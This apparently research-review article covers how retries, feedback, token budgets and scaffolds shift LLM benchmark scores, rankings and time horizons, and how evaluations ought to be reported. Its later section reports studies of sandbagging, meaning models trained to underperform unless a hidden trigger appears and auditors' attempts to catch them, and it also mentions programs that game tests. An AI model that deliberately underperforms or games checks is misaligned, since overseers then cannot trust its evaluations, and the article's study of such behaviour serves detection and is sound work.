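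Feedback can include information that a user wouldn't have, such as expected outputs from a reference solution that only the evaluator has. A user who wants a program for a problem that nobody has solved can run the code and see it crash, but can't tell the model what the correct output should have been. When an evaluation supplies correct outputs, the score reflects both the model's ability and the information it was given from the known solution.

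Even realistic feedback does not justify grading on the same tests that were used to give it. The developer also needs the program to work on inputs that no test covers, so the evaluator can show the model every detail of some tests and grade it on others. The exception is a program that will only ever receive the inputs in the tests, since a lookup table would then be a correct solution.

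## How retries change model rankings and reported scores

Evaluators who agree on what feedback is realistic still have to choose how many submissions to allow and how much work a model may do between them. Published scores often omit these choices. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 papers, leaderboards and model announcements in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* and found that 42 give no token limit and 28 don't give the number of answers a model could submit per run. In the sources that do give a submission limit, it is one.

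### Repeated submissions on frontier benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured how much these choices matter. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover software tasks (SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench), research-level mathematics (FrontierMath), expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE), and medical questions (HealthBench). They also reused the institute's results on two hacking benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

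The main experiment changed three things at once. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, far more than usual. When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary. The model could also submit up to 999 answers, and after each one it was invited to refine that answer or try something substantially different.

In one condition, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. On HealthBench, it reported the number of points instead. In the other condition, the scaffold returned the message "Your answer has been saved" whether the answer was right or wrong. This is a blind retry with the earlier work still in context, and the request for another answer doesn't reveal whether the last one failed.

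The table shows how many percentage points each change added. The first two columns compare the first submission with the best one. The third column, averaged over both conditions, compares the largest budget typical of published evaluations with the budget in this study.

| Benchmark | More submissions, no feedback | More submissions, correctness feedback | More tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
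| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 9.3 | 25.2 | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 0.3 |

The gains from extra submissions and extra tokens cannot be fully separated, because a run with more submissions also uses more tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, about 14 percent of runs first succeeded on a second or later submission, while only 0.3 percent first succeeded after the typical limit of 16 million tokens. Nearly all of the benefit of resubmitting would therefore have appeared within that limit.

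FrontierMath showed the opposite pattern. Nearly 12 percent of runs first succeeded after the typical limit of one million tokens, while only about 6 percent needed more than one submission. At least 5 percentage points of the gain must therefore come from first submissions that needed more tokens than that limit. However, the FrontierMath set has only 12 tasks, so a single task is worth about eight percentage points.

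The effect of the summaries is unknown, because McFadyen and colleagues never varied them separately. Yen and colleagues found that summaries hardly matter for short functions, but this may not hold for runs of several million tokens.

### What the verdict adds on real software tasks

On SWE-Bench Pro, about four fifths of the gain from resubmitting occurred without any feedback. The verdict added only three points, though the difference was statistically significant. By contrast, Yen and colleagues measured gains of 17 and 26 points from binary feedback for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on short functions.

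The results probably differ partly because the models had different tools. In Yen and colleagues' runs, the model could only write text, so the verdict was its only evidence that the program had failed. On SWE-Bench Pro, the model could run the code and write its own tests between submissions. The baselines also differ. Yen and colleagues compared feedback with fresh attempts, while the SWE-Bench Pro runs compared it with blind retries that included the earlier work and an invitation to reconsider it.

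The scores for blind retries count the best attempt rather than the last. On SWE-Bench Pro this makes no difference, because models that found a correct program kept it, but on HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

Correctness feedback mattered most on HLE. The published gains and ratios imply that success rose from about 24 percent on the first submission to 33 percent without feedback and 50 percent with it. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent guessing by elimination. Elimination could still explain part of the gain, because some of the remaining questions may have only a few plausible answers and the gain built up over a dozen or so submissions.

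A higher limit on submissions would have changed little on SWE-Bench Pro. With feedback, 69 percent of runs succeeded, and nearly all the rest ended because the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Only 0.3 percent ran out of tokens. Strong models with tools evidently also get stuck on one answer, as Qwen3 Coder Flash did on short functions.

### Older and newer models

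Resubmission would change the ranking of models only if it helped some much more than others. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was almost unrelated to a model's release date. On HLE and TerminalBench, newer models tended to gain less, probably because they had already solved more tasks on the first submission. Single-submission scores on those two benchmarks may therefore slightly exaggerate newer models' lead. With only six models, the evidence for these patterns is weak.

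Splitting the token budget also helped older models more than newer ones on all five benchmarks. When McFadyen and colleagues used ten short runs instead of one long run with the same total number of tokens, the share of tasks solved rose from 67.3 to 70.1 percent on SWE-Bench Pro and from 65.7 to 72.0 percent on TerminalBench. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs, so an evaluation made up of short runs would understate their lead.

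At the largest budgets, newer models usually scored higher than older ones. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six models, the newer model scored higher in 14 on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, 13 on HLE, and only 10 on SWE-Bench Pro, where one pair tied. On HealthBench, release date hardly predicted the score.

### Budget caps and apparent progress

The token budget can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 article that draws on the same research, measures improvement using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to complete a task that the model has a given probability of completing.

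On the institute's hacking tasks, the best current models had an 80 percent time horizon of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The institute had earlier estimated that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months with the smaller budget. At that rate, the sevenfold increase from the larger budget corresponds to about 13 months of progress.

A cap has this effect because longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts them off first. For each task, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a person would take. It found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

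The larger budget also made the trend about 60 percent steeper for models released over the past year, which would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. AISI attributes the steeper trend to newer models making better use of extra tokens.

That explanation may not hold for every kind of task. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds no consistent trend over time in how much models gain per extra token. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, this gain rose strongly with release date on the hacking tasks and fairly strongly on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, but hardly at all on SWE-Bench Pro or HLE. Faster apparent progress at larger budgets may therefore be partly specific to the hacking tasks.

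AISI's comparison does not show how much retries contribute. At both token budgets, the scaffold told the models whether they had succeeded, so the comparison shows the effect of more tokens when models already have feedback. AISI also reports little benefit from extra tokens on HealthBench, and expects the most benefit where an agent can check its own work by running code or testing an exploit.

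AISI reports a 25 percent improvement on software tasks, far more than the tiny gains from tokens in the table above, because it started from a smaller token budget. AISI compared one million tokens with ten million, whereas the table starts from 7.3 million on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, and most of the improvement comes before those starting points.

### How feedback changes the gap between models

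Feedback can affect rankings more than tokens do, because models differ so much in how they use it. The table shows the gap Yen and colleagues found between the best and worst model after five attempts, in percentage points, with and without feedback. For the coding benchmarks, "detailed feedback" means test details. For AdvancedIF, the instruction-following benchmark, it means the grader's verdict on each requirement.

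| Benchmark | Fresh attempts | Binary feedback | Detailed feedback | Change from fresh to detailed (95 percent interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval Pro | 10.8 | 29.2 | 51.7 | +40.8 (12.5 to 52.5) |
| MBPP Pro | 18.5 | 32.6 | 31.1 | +12.6 (−7.4 to 29.6) |
| AdvancedIF | 33.3 | not compared | 6.7 | −26.7 (−43.3 to −3.3) |

With feedback, the gap on HumanEval Pro grew almost fivefold, and four models that had looked similar differed widely. The gap on MBPP Pro also grew, but the interval includes zero, so chance could explain the change.

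On AdvancedIF, the gap nearly disappeared because feedback made the tasks too easy to separate the models. Four of the seven models solved all 30 tasks with feedback, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had ranked last without it.

The order of the models changed less than the gaps. The next table ranks the four coding models under each protocol.

| Model | MBPP Pro: fresh, binary, details | HumanEval Pro: fresh, binary, details |
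| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3, 2, 2 | 4, 3, 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 4, 4 |

Sonnet came first in all six comparisons. The clearest change was on HumanEval Pro, where Gemini rose from last to second when models retried with feedback. Someone who planned to use a model with a test suite but relied on scores from fresh attempts would have ruled out Gemini, even though it was almost as good as Sonnet with feedback.

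Rankings changed more on CLBench's domain-knowledge tasks, but the evidence is weaker. With feedback, GPT-5.2 fell from joint first of six models to fifth, and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from joint third to first. However, the models tied for first without feedback had each solved only four of 28 tasks. The models also had different critics, which may explain some of the reordering.

*EvoCode-Bench (2026)* found a similar change in longer coding projects. Its agents build a project over several rounds as new requirements and corrections arrive, and later rounds keep the tests from earlier ones. In single-round scoring, each round starts from a correct version of the project so far. The agent that scored best this way came third when agents had to continue from their own code, and most agents scored 22 to 40 points lower. This is a broader test than retrying, because an agent has to work with its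 own earlier mistakes as well as repair the latest one.

### Choosing a model from a few tasks

A developer who wants to pick a model for a retry loop can usually afford only a small trial. Yen and colleagues simulated this choice with their four coding models:

1. They divided the tasks of each benchmark into two halves, with about 20 tasks in each.
2. From one half, they drew ten tasks and picked the model with the best average score over three runs.
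3. On the other half, they measured how many tasks that model solved within five attempts with test details.
4. They repeated this for many random draws and then swapped the halves.

The table shows the percentage of new tasks solved by the model chosen for its score on five fresh attempts, and by the model chosen for its score on three attempts with feedback. The three attempts with feedback cost about the same as the five fresh attempts or less.

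| Benchmark | Chosen by fresh attempts | Chosen by attempts with feedback | Difference (95 percent interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP Pro | 90.2 | 98.4 | +8.3 (1.8 to 19.9) |
| HumanEval Pro | 70.8 | 96.8 | +26.0 (6.8 to 44.7) |

On HumanEval Pro, picking a model by fresh attempts was no better than picking at random, which would give 72.5 percent on average, the mean of the four models' scores with test details. Sonnet has the best score on both measures over all 40 tasks, but the models' scores on fresh attempts are too close for ten tasks to identify the best one. Three of the four models are within 3.3 points of each other, so the pick is mostly luck. With feedback, the differences are large enough to show up in a small sample.

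The intervals are wide because the benchmarks are small, but Yen and colleagues tried twenty other ways of dividing the tasks, and the benefit stayed positive on both benchmarks in all of them.

The design also favours selection with feedback, because the final measurement uses the same kind of feedback. That is reasonable for a developer who will run the model in such a loop. But the trial may partly select the model that makes best use of leaked tests. The experiment also doesn't show which trial is better for a user who will take the first answer.

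### Claude Code, Codex and time horizons

Parts of the scaffold other than feedback and budgets could also change a score. METR publishes widely cited time horizons for software tasks, and critics have argued that models can do more in products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex than in METR's general-purpose scaffolds. METR tested this claim in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

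For Opus, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. For GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in which several copies of the model propose each action and others rate the proposals. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7 percent of bootstrap samples, so the two were about even. Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5 percent, which leans towards Triframe, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

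METR also checked whether Claude Code needed more tokens, but raising the budget for Opus from 8 to 32 million barely changed the preliminary estimate. The contrast with AISI's sevenfold increase is probably due to METR's higher starting budget, which was over three times AISI's lower budget. The tasks and models also differ.

The products add more elaborate prompts, to-do lists and, in Claude Code, helper agents, but the model was not told whether its answer was correct in any of the four combinations. The products are also designed to work with a user, and the tests had none. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do more if the user wanted. METR's result is therefore weak evidence of how well these products work when a person reads the output and reports what is wrong.

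Other scaffolds have made a larger difference. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web searches and files. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only 6 for GPT-5.5. A software fault affected many of the Opus runs, and counting those runs as failures reduces the Opus gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, so the gap doesn't come only from how the scaffolds organise the work.

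### Which comparisons survive

Absolute scores are the least stable when the protocol changes. Gemini 3 Flash solves 25 or 89 percent of the same HumanEval Pro tasks depending on the feedback, and the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks is 2 or 14 hours depending on the token budget. The size of a model's lead is almost as unstable, as it can grow fivefold or vanish when models receive feedback.

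Rankings hold up better than scores, especially at the top and bottom. Sonnet ranked first under every type of feedback in the coding comparison, while Gemini and DeepSeek swapped places. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which scores shifted across scaffolds but the order of the models stayed stable. MIRI likewise reports that models trained with more compute score higher at any token budget. But *EvoCode-Bench* shows that even first place can change when the new protocol tests something the old one didn't.

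Some changes in method affect estimates of progress more than others. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and different evaluation software, its new time horizons for 14 models generally fell within the old intervals. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with different treatments of the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although including failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent. An error that shifts every model's horizon by about the same proportion has little effect on the slope of the trend line.

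A token cap hurts the best models most because they attempt the longest tasks. Retries may also affect models unequally. Single attempts would still show the right rate of progress if feedback helped every model by a similar amount, but they would understate it if newer models make better use of feedback, as some of the training results suggest they could. But on SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues found that a plain verdict raised eventual success less for newer models than for older ones. Nobody seems to have measured the trend with feedback that includes test details, where models differ most.

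## What a retry result shows about capability

Successes are much stronger evidence than failures about what a model can do. A valid success, meaning one that doesn't exploit the grading or copy leaked tests, shows that the model can do the task when it gets that feedback. A failure after K attempts shows only that the model didn't succeed under this protocol. It might have succeeded with a different prompt, better tools or one more attempt.

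*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. In the paper's example of translating single words from French to English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary is not.

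How much a successful retry shows about a model's capability depends on how much of the answer the feedback gives away. When the feedback is only the word "Failed" or a compiler's error message, the model still has to find the fix itself. A model given a list of every test with its expected output can pass by copying. A critique from someone who knows the grading criteria lies somewhere in between, and the evaluator has to judge how much of the answer it reveals.

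Under this definition, it is very hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might work. Even with a fixed prompt, a few failures are weak evidence. A model that solves a task 5 percent of the time will fail five independent attempts in a row 77 percent of the time, but it has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. After five independent failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on a model's success rate is 45 percent.

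Retries aren't independent, so an evaluator can learn less from five of them than from five fresh attempts. Qwen3 Coder Flash repeated itself so often that five attempts contained only about three different programs. This kind of repetition shows that a model gets stuck after a failure, but not whether it would have solved the task from a fresh start.

### Three questions that need different protocols

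"Can the model do this?" may mean at least three things, and a protocol that answers one of them can mislead about the others.

| Question | Attempts and feedback | Result to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How reliable is the model unaided? | One attempt per run, no feedback, several runs | Average success, and how often every run succeeds |
| How useful is it with a reviewer? | The comments a reviewer would really make, for as many rounds as the reviewer would accept | Share of work accepted, and the reviewer's time |
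| How much could a determined user get out of it? | The best tools and prompts available to that user, and many attempts | Best attempt, by a check the user could run |

Results can depend more on how success is defined than on which model is tested. Suppose a model solves a task in 90 percent of independent attempts. It has a 99.999 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 59 percent chance of succeeding all five times. The first figure describes what a user can get by retrying with a good test suite, while the second matters to a company that plans to run the model unattended. In comments on NIST's draft guidance, Princeton University researchers call accuracy necessary but insufficient and say reliability should be a separate evaluation objective.

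METR ran a study in March 2026 that shows how poorly test results can reflect a code change's usefulness to a reviewer. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project, and these four reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main analysis, METR submitted only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

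To allow for disagreement among reviewers, METR also had the maintainers judge 47 human-written changes that these projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68 percent. METR divided the models' approval rates by 68 percent, so a model with a raw rate of 34 percent scores 50. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

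Some of the rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. Others were more serious because the change broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. In those cases the program passed the tests without doing the task, so the success wasn't valid. More attempts can make this worse if the loop stops at the first program that passes, because the scaffold submits that program even if a maintainer would reject it.

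METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and METR expects that better prompting and elicitation could fix many of the remaining problems. The test score would overestimate the models if taken as a measure of finished work, and the maintainers' verdict on a single attempt would probably underestimate them if taken as the limit of their ability.

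To measure how useful a model is when it works with a reviewer, researchers could send the maintainers' comments back to the model and count how many rounds each change needed. METR suggests a similar study, comparing how long AI agents and people take to produce a finished change. The result has to include the reviewer's time, because if a maintainer must explain every fault in detail, it may be quicker to write the change without the model.

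The most that a determined user could obtain depends on who the user is. UK AISI points out that malicious actors differ in their technical skill, in their knowledge of the subject and in the computing power they can afford. Someone with little expertise may be unable to check the answers, and a best-attempt score is then too generous. A skilled group with a copy of the model's weights could also fine-tune it, which goes beyond any retry protocol. (Greenblatt and colleagues leave such users out of their definition of possessing a capability, because it covers only what prompts can bring out.)

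In Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, a capture-the-flag hacking benchmark, a task may come with several alternative prompts. The benchmark's original method runs each task ten times per prompt and counts it as solved if any run succeeds. With three prompts, a model that succeeds in only 5 percent of runs would be counted as solving the task 79 percent of the time. This scoring is fair for measuring what an attacker with time to spare could achieve, but it greatly overstates how reliably the model hacks.

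### What evaluators should do before they report a failure

A failure is more informative when the evaluator has worked hard to prevent it. Under METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines, the evaluator improves the prompts, tools and scaffold on a development set of tasks, then measures the model on a separate test set. Before moving to the test set, the evaluator fixes spurious failures and tries to address every other major cause of failure, or at least the five most important. If the model then does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the evaluator may have tailored the set-up to the development tasks.

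The set-up of a retry protocol includes the number of attempts (K), the wording of the feedback and the amount of history. An evaluator who tries six versions of the feedback on the test tasks and reports the best one has partly selected for luck. Choosing K after seeing where the scores level off creates the same problem.

METR's distinction between spurious and real failures also helps evaluators decide what feedback may contain. A failure counts as spurious if the model lacked information that the evaluator could supply by adding the same text to every prompt, such as the current date or an explanation of how the tools work. Needing a hint specific to one task counts as a real failure. By this standard, a general reminder to check edge cases removes a spurious obstacle, while a critique that explains the faulty step in one program helps with a real one. METR treats an ambiguous task as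 a bug, however, so a failure caused by the function name missing from the bank-account task would count as spurious.

The guidelines also list warning signs, such as a model scoring 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, which may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or that a lucky guess can score highly. Reporting only the best attempt, the 9, would hide this variation. METR asks evaluators to read every test run that fell short of full marks and describe why it failed. It also asks them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team would later try to prove them wrong. METR had not yet used this procedure for a full evaluation when it published it.

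UK AISI's protocol, published in July 2025, is a checklist for the institute's own researchers. Its steps include setting a suitable baseline, deciding on the type of analysis, running a small pilot study and keeping test data from leaking into development. The researchers also report elicitation methods that didn't work. This matters for retries because a reader who sees only the feedback format that helped can't tell how many others the evaluator tried.

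More specific advice on dividing the tasks comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends three sets with no tasks in common:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, for looking at the model's behaviour by hand.
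- A tuning set of 70 to 80 percent of the tasks, for trying out prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set of 20 to 30 percent, which the evaluator doesn't look at until tuning is complete.

The guide calls tuning on the reported tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also recommends that evaluators record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why.

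These percentages don't suit the small benchmarks common in research on retries. Reserving 20 to 30 percent of the 45 sound MBPP Pro tasks that Yen and colleagues used would leave 9 to 13 for the final score, so each task would be worth about 8 to 11 percentage points. The International Network presents the split as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks in the exploratory and tuning sets matters more than their share of the total. An evaluator with few tasks could develop the feedback text using a different benchmark and keep all 45 for the final measurement.

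### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

These choices matter outside research because AI companies use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. These typically set capability or risk thresholds and describe what the company will do if a model reaches them. Greenblatt and colleagues reported in 2024 that major AI companies planned to use fine-tuning to elicit capabilities in their evaluations. They cited documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

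*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The median for risk analysis and evaluation, which covers thresholds, was 17 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, so it is unclear how much the frameworks bind them. The scores measure only what the companies have written down, and their actual practice may be better or worse.

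With wording like this, the outcome can depend on the test protocol. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards once a model solves 60 percent of a set of 100 coding tasks. The hypothetical model from the earlier example solves 55 percent with one attempt, 62.5 percent with two independent attempts and 75 percent with one retry after feedback, so it crosses the threshold under only the last two protocols. If the framework doesn't fix the number of attempts and the feedback in advance, the company can decide whether the safeguards apply by choosing a protocol after seeing the results.

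Legislators have started to rely on these documents. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each time a developer violates its own, although Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, companies can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. The code requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and nobody can reproduce a retry score without the text of the feedback.

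Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that elicitation was adequate. They think many such assumptions can't currently be justified well. For retries, a developer would have to explain why a limit of, say, three attempts comes close enough to what users of the deployed model could do. McFadyen and colleagues found gains from extra submissions, which suggests that a limit of one attempt would often be hard to defend.

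### When a model withholds its ability

The guidelines so far assume that the model is trying to do the task. If it were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, its failure would not be evidence of inability.

The earliest experiment here used models with a known hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model from DeepSeek to write good programs when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate Pythia-1B, a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good programs without the password. On problems from APPS and MBPP, fine-tuning the locked model on a few good solutions recovered most of its ability, and on tasks with long answers a single solution was often enough.

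When researchers had only poor solutions but could tell good answers from bad, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability in many cases, though less reliably. Because this training changes the model's weights, the result is not evidence that showing a locked model its score in the prompt would recover any of that ability.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by UK AISI, tested whether evaluators could catch models that underperform on purpose. A red team prepared five models, two of which did this, and a blue team had to identify them.

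The red team made both sandbagging models from Llama 3.3 70B and trained them to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless a trigger was present. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking puzzles. Oak's trigger was easy to overlook, because it was just two-space indentation in the description of its tools instead of the usual four.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. It read transcripts, looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity, and tried to raise their scores with examples of solved tasks and 16 different system prompts. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It even named Cedar as the only model it was confident should be deployed.

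Prompting did more harm than good, because it often raised the scores of honest models as much as those of sandbagging ones. Showing an honest model called Maple a won game of tic-tac-toe raised its score from 5 to 48 percent. The example had shown Maple how to use the tools correctly, and because the opponent always played the same way, Maple could win by copying the moves. The blue team mistook the improvement for strong evidence of sandbagging.

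None of the 16 prompts gave the model its graded answer back and asked for another. One told the model that it was on the first of at most ten iterations and would have to keep improving its answer, and another promised 1,000 points for a correct answer and a penalty of 500 for a wrong one, but both only announced feedback. The study therefore doesn't show whether retries would have exposed Cedar or Oak.

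The hacking puzzles come closest, because a model works on them over many steps and sees an error message when a command fails. Oak often used the wrong field name when it called a tool, and repeated the mistake after receiving an error. The red team noted that a scaffold that accepted the wrong name might have closed the gap between Oak's usual and full performance. METR's guidelines class failures to follow simple formatting as spurious, so an evaluator following them might have recovered Oak's ability without suspecting that it was sandbagging.

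Training was far more effective. In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned models on a single transcript of a stronger model solving one task from the evaluation. This fully restored Cedar's performance, and the team correctly identified Cedar. The team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking puzzles, but in a later test it raised Oak's score on them by 35 points.

The size of such a gain is a poor measure of how much capability a model was hiding. Oak's trigger raised its score by only 13 points, so most of its 35-point gain came from somewhere else. One honest model gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions after the same kind of training, which helped keep it under suspicion. The blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly. The method probably also overstates the gains a little, because the team picked the training checkpoint that improved most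 on the evaluation itself.

A large increase in the score after a retry could mean that the model stopped holding back, or that it learned from the feedback what was wrong, as Gemini 3 Flash evidently did when it received test details. The lack of such an increase would also be inconclusive, since a model imitating a weaker one could imitate its failure to use feedback.

For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on demonstrations of the evaluation tasks, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This is fairly easy in coding, because an evaluator can take a solved problem from the tuning set, but it requires fine-tuning access, which outside evaluators may not have. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that works out for itself when to underperform, so success with password-locked models doesn't guarantee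 success with a model that resists on purpose.

### What to report

In early 2026, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on its draft guidance, that consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". A correction to the 3CB hacking benchmark shows that one missing detail can change what a score means.

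Each 3CB challenge limits the number of turns, or times the model may act, before the run ends. On 1 May 2026, Inspect Evals recorded in its changelog that it had been passing this number to the agent as the limit on submitted answers. A challenge that should have ended after ten turns would instead have allowed ten submissions. Inspect also sends the model a message after each wrong answer if it has attempts left, so the error turned a test without feedback into a retry protocol.

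Extra submissions could matter a great deal on some of the challenges. In one, the model has to find three hidden user accounts and submit their names in alphabetical order. A model that has narrowed the search to five names has ten possible answers left, so a single guess has a 10 percent chance of being right, and ten submissions are enough to try every answer.

Inspect Evals doesn't report how the correction affected scores. It lists a success rate of 81.8 percent for GPT-4o, or nine of the eleven tasks, but not the benchmark version that produced it, so readers can't tell which submission limit applied. If each published score had been listed with the number of submissions allowed, anyone could have spotted the mistake and worked out which results it affected.

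The table below shows what an evaluator could publish, using invented numbers adapted from the earlier 100-task example. Token use is given in prompt tokens, with each output token counted as five.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks | 100 short Python tasks; the evaluator wrote the prompts on 30 other tasks |
| K | 2 attempts, and the prompt states this limit |
| Feedback text | "Failed.", then the call, expected output and actual output for at most two failed visible tests |
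| History | The first program and its feedback, in full |
| Stopping rule | Stop when a program passes all visible tests, or after attempt 2 |
| Tests shown | 3 visible tests per task; 10 hidden tests are added for grading and never trigger a retry |
| First-attempt score | 55% (58% on the visible tests alone) |
| Blind-retry score | 62.5%, from a fresh attempt at the same 42 failed tasks, with no earlier program or verdict |
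| Score with feedback | 75% (81% on the visible tests alone) |
| Gain over blind retry | 12.5 points, 95 percent interval 5 to 20, paired by task |
| Runs | One set of first attempts; two second attempts per failed task in each condition, averaged |
| Average cost per task | 1,900 for one attempt, 2,698 with a blind retry, 2,866 with feedback |
| Check for cheating | The evaluator read every repaired program and found none that special-cased a test |

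Someone who will use the model's first answer can expect a success rate of 55 percent. A developer who has tests before the program is written can expect closer to 75 percent with a retry, at about one and a half times the cost of a single attempt. The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests grew from three points to six on the second attempt, so some of the second programs passed only the tests the model had seen.

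A full report would also give the model's exact version, the sampling settings and the complete prompts. It would list the reason for each failure that remains after the second attempt, as METR asks, because the next evaluator would try different changes after a timeout, a misread task or a repeat of the first attempt.
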